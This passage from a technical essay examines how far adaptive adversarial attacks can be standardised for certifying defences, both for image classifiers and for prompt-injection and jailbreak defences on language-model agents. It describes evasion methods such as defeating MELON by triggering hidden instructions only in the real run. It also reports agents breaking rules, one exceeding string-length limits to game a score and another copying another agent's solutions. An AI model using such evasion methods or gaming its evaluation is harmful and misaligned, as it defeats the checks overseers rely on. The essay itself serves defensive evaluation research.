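A hundred steps of this attack cut robust accuracy from the developers' claimed 13.1% to 0% for a network with ordinary training, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for one with adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. The CIFAR-10 challenge network, which also relies on adversarial training, still keeps about 44% under the strongest known attacks, so k-Winners-Take-All had made adversarial training less effective. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same thing in other defences combined with adversarial training. A network doesn't learn to resist adversarial examples if the attack used in training can't find them.

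AutoAttack had also exposed most of the exaggeration in a similar network, with far less computation. The expert attack takes 100 steps with 20,000 perturbed copies each, or two million copies per image, whereas Square Attack, the AutoAttack component that worked best on that network, makes only 5,000 queries. But computation alone would not have been enough for the expert attack, because PGD can take any number of steps along a useless gradient, and someone had to look at the plot to see what kind of average would help.

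### How far the scores fell

It is harder to suspect Athalye and colleagues of choosing easy targets in their earlier study, because they examined every defence accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that results from how the defence works. Tailored attacks cut accuracy to 0% for four of the seven, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. They count the one left at 55% as partly broken and the other six as completely broken.

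For defences with non-differentiable parts, the attackers ran the real defence to compute the output and used a smooth substitute only to compute the gradient. When they used the substitute for the output as well, the attack was many times weaker on one defence and completely ineffective on another.

The remaining two defences used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute their developers' claims. One, the training method behind the CIFAR-10 challenge network, kept 47% accuracy. The other kept 15% under a tighter limit on pixel changes. A certifier needs a test that some products can pass, and these results suggest that a test using tailored attacks would not fail every product.

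Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences because each illustrated a different idea, and they report the results for every one. All but one of the teams that developed the defences replied to them, and all who replied agreed that the attacks worked. None of the attacks needed new techniques. The developers had mostly reused an adaptive attack that had defeated an earlier defence, without considering how to change it for their own.

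The same thing happened in 2024 with a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere". It makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, classifies them from several layers of one network, and combines the results with CrossMax. This operation rescales the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then takes the third-highest score for each class. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) added improvements to their attack one at a time. They used 100 images each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes.

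| Attack (each row after PGD adds to the one above) | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Images made on a version with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the defence's random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

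Removing CrossMax from the attackers' working copy lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 54.0% to 32.6%, the largest drop from any of the improvements to plain PGD. CrossMax had been masking the useful gradients. Images that fooled the simpler version usually fooled the real defence as well.

The comparison is a little unfair to AutoAttack, because the defence is randomised and RobustBench excludes randomised models for this reason. Even plain PGD did better than AutoAttack once it took enough steps. However, AutoAttack's variant for randomised models may still be weaker than an adaptive attack. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a randomised ensemble that kept 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and almost none under adaptive attacks. AutoAttack's program printed a warning about the randomness that recommended this variant, but the variant contains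 only gradient attacks, which can fail when the models in the ensemble mask their gradients.

Experts make mistakes too. In the first version of their report, some of the same researchers built the attack in stages and measured the pixel changes afresh at each stage, so the total change could be ten times larger than the threat model allowed. Stanislav Fort, one of the designers of the defence, found the error. The corrected attack still broke most of the images, but the figures first published were unfair to the defence. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images to a file and use a separate program to check them against the limit and the original defence. Many people have used and checked AutoAttack's code, whereas an expert may write an attack program for a single evaluation.

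### Defences for language models

Language models have no equivalent of PGD that works as reliably. The attacker has to search through possible wordings, and a small edit can change the model's behaviour unpredictably. People working by hand often beat the algorithms. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025; USENIX Security 2026), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The defences included adding instructions to the prompt, retraining the model on known attacks, filtering suspicious text and relying on a secret check. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had originally reported rates near zero.

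Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, an automated search, and a public competition for human attackers. All four repeat a cycle of proposing an attack, scoring the result, selecting the most promising attempts and updating the strategy. In the automated search, one language model rewrites earlier attempts using the target's responses, and a second scores each new attempt from 1 to 10. The search could make up to 800 queries per case.

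They used AgentDojo to test defences for agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email. This open-source framework from ETH Zurich gives an agent an ordinary task and hides the attacker's instructions in the material the agent reads. The table shows the results for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. "Fixed attack" is the standard text supplied with AgentDojo, and the second column shows how often the agent completed its ordinary tasks.

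| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of fixed attack | Success of search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting (marks where text comes from) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
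| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON (secret check) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

A certifier who used only the fixed attack would have given PIGuard and MELON perfect scores. The results also depend on the underlying model. On OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even with no defence, so it could not show whether any defence helped. The search succeeded in 75% of cases without a defence and in 47% to 81% with one, well below the headline figure of 90%. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would have raised these rates, but they did not test this.

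Most of the table compares replaying a stored attack with searching for a new one. This differs from comparing AutoAttack with an expert, because AutoAttack also searches afresh on every model. Nasr and colleagues ran the same search algorithm on each defence without tuning its settings, and much of the adaptation came from the feedback the algorithm received. The results for MELON give a better idea of what knowledge of a defence adds. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent tries the same actions. On a Llama 3.3 model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without explicit knowledge of MELON. When the attacking model received MELON's paper and implementation details, it learned to make the hidden instructions take effect only in the real run, and success rose to 95%.

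The competition had more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Human and automated attacks were both tried on 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a model and a defence. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. The participants didn't know which defence they faced, or whether there was one, so they had to adapt to what they saw the agent do.

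People succeeded in every scenario, though most of their attempts failed. Against MELON, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any of the six model configurations tested. MELON would therefore have met a requirement to block 95% of attempts, but not a requirement to block every attempt.

### Attacks made for a particular model

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, tailored attacks to a model that already resisted the known ones. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the best performers on AgentDojo. The strongest attack from the standard set succeeded in 11% of cases.

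CAISI's staff and attackers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on a random selection of tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office. They tested these attacks on other office tasks that they had set aside, and the strongest succeeded in 81% of cases. Testing on separate tasks matters because an attack fitted closely to a few tasks might work only on those. The new attacks also worked in the simulated travel, banking and messaging environments, so the weakness lay more in the model than in one set of tasks. This result covers only one model, which newer ones have long since replaced.

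The same tests show that repeating an attack can raise its success rate without any new ideas. Language models give varying answers, so an attack that fails once may succeed the next time. For five kinds of harmful action, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each attack to 80% with 25. CAISI suggests using several attempts where a real attacker could also repeat an attack cheaply.

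Success rates were far lower in a much larger competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran with several AI developers and the British and American institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, or roughly 3%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Success was harder than in the CAISI test because, in most scenarios, the agent also had to give the user a final answer that showed no sign of the attack.

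CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises that every model failed at least once, but the models differed sharply. Participants found a successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. If the roughly 12,000 attempts on Opus had been spread evenly over the scenarios, each with an independent 0.5% chance of success, attacks would have succeeded in about 30 scenarios. Opus's weaknesses must therefore have been concentrated in a minority of scenarios, which an average success rate does not show.

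The organisers also replayed a selection of the successful attacks on other models. Those that had worked on Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on others, but those that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never succeeded on Opus. A laboratory that tested a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones would therefore have learned almost nothing about it.

### Selected defences, large budgets and crowds

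None of these studies measures how often a tailored attack would overturn a certificate. Except in the 2018 survey, the researchers picked defences to cover a range of ideas, and nearly all the defences came from academic papers. A supplier who expects a demanding assessment might submit a stronger defence. But acceptance at a leading conference is some evidence that independent reviewers found a defence credible, and those reviewers had not noticed the weaknesses either.

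Nasr and colleagues also left out an important class of defences, agents that plan all their actions from the user's request before they read any outside material, so hidden instructions cannot change the plan. They skipped these agents because attacks on them were guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, though they point out that such agents can handle only some kinds of task. Their finding that none of the twelve defences was robust therefore applies to defences that try to make a model recognise or ignore bad instructions, not to agents that limit what those instructions can do.

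Attackers' budgets also complicate the results. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed a large amount of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence works at all, not how much computing power it takes to break. Comparing two defences requires more care. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives each technique within a category the same number of queries, on the principle that success rates over several attempts are comparable only at equal budgets. In Gray Swan's competition, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Twice as many attempts would probably have produced about twice as many successes, so the raw count depends as much on the length of the competition as on the models.

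A crowd is also much stronger than the typical person in it. Three people attempted all 29 of the scenarios that Nasr and colleagues compared. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the automated search's 69%. The comparison is rough for both sides, because people spent more effort on some scenarios than on others and the search had only one run at each. These individual results are still closer to a certifier's situation than the crowd's 100%, because a laboratory would assign a few people to a product, not several hundred. Dziemian and colleagues likewise found that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so a laboratory's verdict could depend on whether it employed someone that skilled.

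### A weaker and more realistic attacker

Some researchers object that these attackers are stronger than most systems will ever face. The first version of a paper on the AutoDojo tool, *Adaptive Attacks Expose Superficial Defenses and User-Underspecification Limits in LLM Agents* (2026), describes the adversary of Nasr and colleagues as "largely theoretical" and far stronger than anyone who can only query a deployed agent. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) similarly distinguishes possible attacks from feasible ones, and proposes reporting risk as a function of the attacker's computing effort. If an attacker would have to spend more on an attack than they could gain from it, a certificate for an ordinary product might reasonably ignore that attack.

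The objection is fair to only parts of the work by Nasr and colleagues. Only their gradient attack, which they used on one defence, needed access to the model's weights. When the search succeeded against an agent, its first success usually came within about 100 queries. Its main unrealistic advantage was that it could see the agent's responses and, for the filters, a rating of how suspicious each attempt was. Gray Swan's participants had a similar advantage. They could read the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the participants' success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

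*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a weaker attacker, who can place text where an agent will read it and can tell only whether the attack worked. The attacker doesn't know which defence is running or what the user will ask for, but knows about defences in general from published research. A language model takes a ranked list of earlier attempts, proposes what kind of defence could explain their scores, and writes one new attempt. AutoDojo tries it on several user requests that lead the agent to the same text, and scores it by the number of times the agent obeys. After a small, fixed number of rounds, the program returns the best attempt.

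On agents that used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, five of the ten defences tested kept the standard fixed attack's success rate close to zero. AutoDojo's attacks got past four of those five. PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack but let 28.0% of AutoDojo's through, which the first version of the paper describes as close to the rate without a defence. The search by Nasr and colleagues had succeeded against PIGuard 49% to 71% of the time. Either result would contradict a certificate based on the fixed attack, but the two come from different models and tasks, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much the extra information available to Nasr and colleagues' attacker helped.

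The exception was Progent, whose failure rate stayed close to zero. It works out from the user's request which actions the agent may take and blocks all others. Progent doesn't need to recognise an attack, so rewording the attack achieves little. But defences like this need a clear request, and people often give vague ones. Against PIGuard, AutoDojo succeeded 64% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a message or document asked, because the hidden instruction could then pass for ordinary content.

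The weaker attacker is more practical for certification. Ma and colleagues accept that the attacks by Nasr and colleagues are a valuable worst-case test, but object that people often helped create them, which makes them "neither reproducible nor scalable". AutoDojo needs no expert during the test, and any laboratory can run it with the same instructions and number of rounds.

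## How far the tailoring can itself be automated

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences by hand. They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the defence, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. They sorted their methods into six themes, such as changing the loss or attacking only the most important part of a defence, and no theme applied to more than seven of the defences. But none of their attacks needed a new technique. If experts mostly choose and combine known techniques, a program might be able to do some of the choosing.

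Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, built a program called Adaptive AutoAttack that automates some of this tailoring. They accept that inventing a new type of attack takes creativity and can't yet be fully automated. But they claim that experts also spend a lot of time on trial and error with familiar parts, and that a computer can take this over.

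### Searching over known parts

Adaptive AutoAttack receives a working model with an unknown defence. It has access to every operation the model performs, but not to the paper describing the defence or details of how the developers trained the model. It has to choose an attack algorithm, a version of the model to attack and a loss.

The library contains eight attack algorithms, including PGD and three that AutoAttack also uses: APGD, FAB and Square Attack. The program can change their settings, restart them from random points or average their gradients over a defence's random draws. Yao and colleagues kept some old, weak attacks in the library because a weak attack sometimes gets past a detector that would catch a stronger one.

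The program can also alter the model into a surrogate that is easier to attack. It can delete any layer whose output has the same dimensions as its input, or keep the layer and use a smooth substitute only when computing the gradient. One substitute passes the gradient through unchanged, and two others are small networks that the program trains to imitate the layer. For a defence by Buckman and colleagues, which converts each pixel into a coarse code, accuracy under attack was 18.5% with the unchanged gradient and 3.7% with the larger of the two networks.

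The loss can aim at any error or at particular wrong classes. The choices include matching the class scores of an ordinary image, the method that Tramèr and colleagues used against the detector by Roth and colleagues. If $f$ is the defended model, $t$ the alteration and $s$ the attack with its settings and loss, the program computes

$$x'=s\big(x,\,t(f)\big)$$

and then checks whether $x'$ fools the original model $f$. An image that fools only the surrogate doesn't count.

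There are far too many combinations to try them all, so the program chooses the surrogate first. It runs one standard attack, APGD with cross-entropy, on every available alteration and keeps the one that gives the best results against the real defence.

It then builds a sequence of three attacks by greedy search, choosing the best option at each stage without revisiting earlier choices. It finds the attack that breaks the most images, sets those images aside, and repeats the search twice on the images that remain.

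The program tries 64 candidates to find each attack, using earlier results to choose the next settings. It saves time by successive halving, which drops weak candidates early, although this version keeps a quarter of them each time instead of half. All 64 run on 100 images, the best 16 run on 200, and the best 4 run on 400. That makes 11,200 attacks on individual images, compared with 640,000 if every candidate ran on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

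### Results on 24 defences

Yao and colleagues compared the program with AutoAttack on 24 defended models. On 10 of them, the program found adversarial examples for an additional 3.0% to 50.8% of the test images. On the other 14, its results were similar or slightly better, except on three, where it did worse by at most 0.37 percentage points. Yao and colleagues had strengthened AutoAttack for the comparison by adding smooth substitutes for the non-differentiable parts of defences.

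The upper end of that range depends on a longer time limit. With the standard settings, only nine defences would have shown a difference of 3 points or more, and the largest would have been 38.1. The tenth, a k-Winners-Take-All network with adversarial training, kept 64.91% accuracy under AutoAttack and 63.56% under Adaptive AutoAttack, which normally had at most 3 seconds per image for each attack. When Yao and colleagues raised the limit to 30 seconds, accuracy fell to 17.70%, a weakness that a certifier using the standard limit would have missed.

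The program improved on AutoAttack by no more than 0.08 points on five leading models from RobustBench. All five relied on adversarial training, and every attack the program found was a variation of APGD. Yao and colleagues suggest that their library contained nothing better and that these models had no new type of defence for a tailored attack to exploit. The scores can't show how much each explanation contributed.

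They also compared the program with three attacks that people had designed.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack | Attack designed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector by Stutz and colleagues | 77.64% | 39.54% | 31.6% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| Detector by Hu and colleagues | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |

For the first defence, a longer sequence of eight attacks lowered accuracy to 26.87%, further than the developers' own attack had. The other two defences were among the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues had broken, and the program came within about three points of their results. These results are good evidence against the claim that tailoring can't be automated at all.

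The evidence is weaker for defences that nobody has attacked before. Yao and colleagues assembled the library by studying published adaptive attacks, so it already contained many of the right parts. As a check, they removed NES, the method that had broken k-Winners-Take-All, in one case, and the program still found the alternative attack shown in the table. But they concede that the library will always be incomplete and that experts will still have to design new types of attack.

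### Agents that read the code

A language-model agent is less restricted, because it can read a defence's code and write a new program to attack it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, March 2025) tested how well agents could do this on 75 implementations of defences for image classifiers. Of these, 51 came from research code. To find them, the researchers narrowed more than 600,000 papers down to 211 suitable defences with public code, but they could run the code for only 46 papers, some of which had more than one implementation. The other 24, written to be easy to analyse, came from a Google course on attacking defences.

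The agent can receive the paper, the code, the limit on pixel changes and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images. A separate check measures the model's accuracy on them. By one measure, the attack succeeds if accuracy falls below half its level on unaltered images. This standard is demanding enough that an attack can fail it and still refute the developers' claim. For example, if a model classifies 88% of unaltered images correctly and its developers claim 70% robust accuracy, an attack that reduces accuracy to 50% refutes the claim, but accuracy would have to fall below 44% to count as a break.

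General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built a specialised agent that writes code to run the model on an image, makes that code differentiable, tries a one-step gradient attack, and extends the attack to many steps. In July, the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) added results for a newer model and for several agents combined.

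| Attacker | Teaching versions broken | Real versions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Many failures had little to do with the strength of the defence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real models running in the required form, made 22 differentiable, carried out a one-step attack on 13 and broke 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. A certification scheme could remove some of these obstacles by requiring suppliers to provide a working, documented model.

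Other failures were closer to the work an expert does. When a defence had obfuscated gradients, the agent could follow the gradient but never found the right way to fix the problem. In one case, it replaced a non-differentiable part with an invented gradient that added up the input pixels. Giving the agent a published attack on the same defence didn't noticeably raise its success rate. A stronger model might make better use of such a paper, and a high score on defences with published attacks would then partly measure how well it can reproduce known work.

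These models are all long out of date, but the benchmark appears to have no published results for models from 2026. The project's public logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, cover models only up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 2025 figures are therefore weak evidence of what current agents could do.

### Agents that invent attack algorithms

The closest evidence from 2026 comes from *Claudini* (2026), in which agents wrote attack algorithms for language models. These attacks add a short string of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, to a prompt in order to make the model produce a chosen response. The algorithm tries to minimise

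$$L(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p\big(t_i\mid c(x),t_1,\ldots,t_{i-1}\big),$$

where $x$ is the added string, $c(x)$ is the whole prompt containing it, and $t_1,\ldots,t_T$ are the tokens of the chosen response. The loss is low when the model is likely to give that response. Computing the gradient requires white-box access.

The agent starts with more than 30 published algorithms and their results. It writes a new algorithm, tests it within a fixed computing budget, examines the result and tries again. In the first experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 attacked an OpenAI model that filters unsafe messages for other models. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others. The best published algorithm succeeded on 47.5%, and the best algorithms from two separate agent runs succeeded on 75% and 80%.

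In the second experiment, agents developed attack algorithms by trying to make three unrelated models produce random tokens. The researchers then used these algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist it. The best ones succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best published algorithm after automatic tuning. This shows that the agents had improved the general method, although they had not tailored the attack to that model.

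Like Adaptive AutoAttack, the agents mostly recombined existing parts. *Claudini* reports no fundamentally new algorithm, and most of the agents' versions differed only in their settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to restart a stalled search. *Claudini*'s researchers suspect that their set-up partly explains the lack of novelty, because the agents could only test complete attacks, whereas a person would try smaller ideas and examine why they failed.

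They argue that developers should treat attacks by such agents as the minimum that any new defence must withstand. That seems reasonable as long as nobody assumes that withstanding them is enough. Human competitors beat the automated search by Nasr and colleagues, although that search did not write new algorithms.

### Fixing the search instead of the attack

A certifier could standardise the search for attacks and let the attacks differ between systems. It would run the same program, with the same resources, on every supplier's system to look for weaknesses in that system's defence. Two laboratories would then have to agree on the search, but not on the attack in advance.

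Adaptive AutoAttack comes close to meeting this requirement. Over three independent runs on the same model, its results had a standard deviation of less than 0.2 percentage points. One weakness is that it limits each attack by time, and a faster computer can do more work in 3 seconds. *AutoRISE* (2026), in which a coding agent repeatedly rewrites a program that generates jailbreaks, also sets a fixed time for each test. *Claudini* instead counts arithmetic operations, which would be better for comparing laboratories with different equipment.

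For language models, the budget also has to include the number of attempts. According to figures quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, but attackers succeeded 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. If a scheme allowed a success rate of up to 5%, the model would pass when attackers were given one attempt and fail when they were given 15.

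The scheme would also have to name the agent's exact version, its instructions and the software around it. On the smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, the best algorithm by Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 84% for the best one by Claude Opus 4.6. Different agents can also find different weaknesses. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark of attacks on agents over several rounds, found that three attacking models together produced up to 2.4 times as many unique successful attacks as the best one alone.

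Tools and reference material matter just as much. *Claudini* reports that Claude Opus 4.6's lowest loss rose from 0.12 to 2.12 when it was given only one published algorithm instead of the full library, even though it still had internet access. The agent used that access to find another published attack and download a second model to help with the search. Two laboratories that ran the same agent a month apart could therefore end up with different tools. A scheme could prevent this by supplying a fixed library and blocking the internet, but the agent would then miss any attack published after the library was assembled.

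Fixing the random seed makes an ordinary program's random choices repeatable, but it doesn't reliably make a hosted language model give the same answers. In *Claudini*, the two runs against OpenAI's filter used the same method but produced very different algorithms. Their success rates of 75% and 80% differ by only two of the 40 requests, but if the limit were 78%, the filter would pass on one run and fail on the other. A scheme could require several runs and use the strongest attack from any of them, provided that every laboratory did the same number of runs.

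Someone also has to check that the agent followed the rules. Late in one run, Claude began making the added string longer than the limit, trying many random seeds and starting each search from its previous best answer. These tricks improved its score on the practice request but not on the others. In another run, an agent using GPT-5.5 looked at the solutions of a separate agent on the same computers, and the researchers stopped it and restarted from an earlier point. A laboratory would need to isolate each run, check the attack with a separate program, and follow fixed rules about when a person may intervene. Otherwise, the supervisor's skill could affect the verdict.

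Even a well-specified search can be a poor match for the product. *APEX* (2026) describes trying AutoDojo, the automated attacker that had got past several agent defences, on agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It improved little on the fixed attacks, so the researchers left it out of their stress tests. They limit this finding to that combination of attack and model. If a laboratory counted such a result as passing an adaptive test, it would credit the product with resisting an attack that was hardly stronger than the fixed ones.

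As with any published procedure, suppliers could also run the standard search themselves and adjust a product until the search found nothing, either by fixing real weaknesses or by making the agent miss them.

### When the agent is retired or replaced

Many agents run on hosted models, whose weights stay on the provider's servers. Once the provider retires a model, no laboratory can repeat a search that used it. If the search broke the product, a laboratory can still confirm the failure by rerunning the saved attack program on an archived copy of the product or by checking the altered inputs. If the search found nothing, the laboratory would have to repeat it to confirm the pass, which is no longer possible.

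A scheme could avoid this by using an open-weight agent and storing a copy. The search wouldn't necessarily be weaker, since the open-weight Kimi K2.6 matched or beat Claude Opus 4.6 on both sizes of Meta-SecAlign. The laboratory could also keep a supplier's confidential code on its own computers. But a stored agent becomes less representative of real attackers as better agents appear.

Replacing the attacking agent with a stronger one can change a verdict even if the product stays the same. On AutoAdvExBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13% of the real defences and Claude Opus 4 broke 30%, so several defences would have passed with the older model and failed with the newer one. A certificate would still be accurate if it stated that the product withstood a particular agent with a particular budget, but not if it stated only that the product resists adaptive attacks.

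A scheme could use one version of the agent for a year, so that all suppliers that year faced the same test, and then require products to be retested with its successor. The new agent might still miss weaknesses that the old one would have found. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke more real defences than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it broke only 13 of the 24 teaching versions, while the older model broke 18. The laboratory could reduce this problem by running both agents and giving the product credit only for inputs on which it withstood both. If the older agent was a hosted model that was no longer available, however, the laboratory could reuse only the attacks that agent had already written, and none of those would be tailored to a new product.

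## What repeatability requires and which parts of an expert attack can meet it

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing laboratories of every kind, and CEN-CENELEC apply it to the testing of AI systems. An automated search with a stored agent and a fixed budget could probably meet its requirements. A human expert's work fits less easily, because a laboratory is supposed to know how well its method performs before using it on a customer's product.

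### What ISO/IEC 17025 requires of a laboratory

IECEx's *Checklist for Testing and Calibration Laboratories* (2018), from the international certification system for equipment used in explosive atmospheres, covers the standard clause by clause. Laboratories that use a standard method only have to verify that they can achieve the required performance, but they must validate methods that are non-standard, developed in-house, or modified. Validation can include measuring reference items with known values, deliberately varying the test conditions, and comparing results with other methods or laboratories.

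A lot therefore depends on what counts as a standard method, a point raised in *40.5 Question on Validation / Verification of methods*, a question put to European Accreditation, the umbrella body for Europe's accreditors. Luxembourg's accreditation body, OLAS, leaves the decision to its technical auditors. Under its *Guidelines for checking and validating test, calibration and medical biology methods* (2019), publication in a scientific journal can give a method the status of a reference standard. AutoAttack might qualify on that basis, at least for the classifiers it suits, but an attack newly designed for one product would not.

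A laboratory that changes a validated method must also work out what the change affects and, if necessary, validate it again. Tailored attacks change with every product, so this rule, read literally, would require a new validation each time. But the standard also provides for method development, which it treats as a planned activity, carried out by competent people with adequate resources and reviewed periodically. An expert's search for an attack could count as method development, and the finished attack program would then be the method.

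A contract can also keep a laboratory from changing an unsuitable test. Suppose a supplier orders a test with AutoAttack and the product turns out to be randomised. The laboratory must tell the supplier that the method is inappropriate, but it may deviate from the agreed method only if it documents and justifies the change and the supplier accepts it. The supplier may prefer the easier test. IECEx notes that a customer can accept deviations in advance, so a certification scheme could require applicants to do so.

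The laboratory must also evaluate measurement uncertainty, the range of values it could reasonably attribute to what it measured. If a supplier wants a pass-or-fail verdict, the laboratory needs a decision rule that accounts for the risks of false acceptance and false rejection. Such a rule can still give the wrong verdict. The CIFAR-10 challenge network scored 47.04% under twenty-step PGD, and sampling error gives a 95% interval of roughly 46.1% to 48.0%. Even a cautious rule would accept the network against a pass mark of 46%, although stronger attacks bring its score below that mark.

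The usual interval accounts for the choice of images but not for adversarial examples that the attack missed. When a method rules out a rigorous calculation of uncertainty, the standard lets a laboratory estimate it from theory or practical experience. For attacks, that experience could include Croce and Hein's retests of 49 deterministic models, 13 of which fell more than 10 points below their published scores. But it is hard to know whether a new product resembles those 13 or the other 36.

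### Variation within and between laboratories

The ISO 5725 series contains the standard statistics for comparing laboratories. Its second part, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Accuracy (Trueness and Precision) of Measurement Methods and Results* (2021), models a single result $y$ as

$$y=m+B+e.$$

Here $m$ is the average result over all laboratories, $B$ is the amount by which one laboratory's results tend to differ from that average, and $e$ is the random error in each measurement. To estimate them, organisers send identical samples to several laboratories, and each laboratory measures its samples several times. If $s_r^2$ is the variance of repeated results within a laboratory and $s_L^2$ is the variance between laboratories, the reproducibility variance is

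$$s_R^2=s_L^2+s_r^2.$$

(ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025), the current edition of this part, lists only corrected typos, consistent subscripts and updated references as its main changes.)

For a fixed attack that every laboratory runs from the same code, $B$ should be close to zero and $e$ comes mostly from random starting points. $B$ can be much larger when laboratories use different implementations, as Cinà and colleagues found with APGD. For tailored attacks, $B$ can dominate. The two attacks on Xie and colleagues' random-resizing defence left it with 32.8% and 0.0% accuracy. If these results had come from two laboratories, the average would have been 16.4% and the values of $B$ would have been plus and minus 16.4 points. Rerunning either attack would have changed its result much less.

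Staff changes also matter, because a "laboratory" in these statistics is a combination of operator, equipment and site. A team that shares the work counts as one operator, and any change in the team creates a different operator. A company that loses its best attacker is therefore no longer the same laboratory, even if it keeps its name and accreditation.

Repeatability is hard to measure for an expert's search. The Bureau of Indian Standards requires the same operator to repeat a measurement independently, as if each sample were a different material. A chemist can come close to this, and organisers who fear that earlier results will influence later ones can disguise the samples with codes. An expert who has broken a defence already knows how to break it the second time. Disguising the product wouldn't help much, because the expert has to read the product's code to attack it. A certifier can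 rerun the finished attack program or give the product to a new team, but cannot have the same team search for the same flaw twice with no memory of it.

Results can agree perfectly and still be wrong. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), the first part of the series, distinguishes precision, the agreement between results, from trueness, the agreement between their long-run average and the true value. A fixed attack that never overcomes a defence's gradient masking would be extremely precise but could still overstate robust accuracy by tens of percentage points.

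To measure that error, a laboratory needs an accepted reference value. ISO allows this to come from theory, certified values or the agreed results of joint experiments. In attack testing, a mathematical proof of robustness can sometimes supply one. Otherwise, the best substitute is something like the lowest combined curve Cinà and colleagues build from all the attacks they run, but a better attack would lower it.

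ISO 5725 also covers only results on a continuous scale. Robust accuracy and attack success rate are close enough to continuous, but a verdict of "broken" or "not broken" isn't. A separate ISO specification, *Reproducibility of the level of detection (LOD) of binary methods* (2023), covers yes-or-no tests for a quantity such as the content of a chemical. Chemists can prepare samples with less and less of a substance and see when laboratories stop detecting it, but flaws in a defence have no obvious counterpart to concentration.

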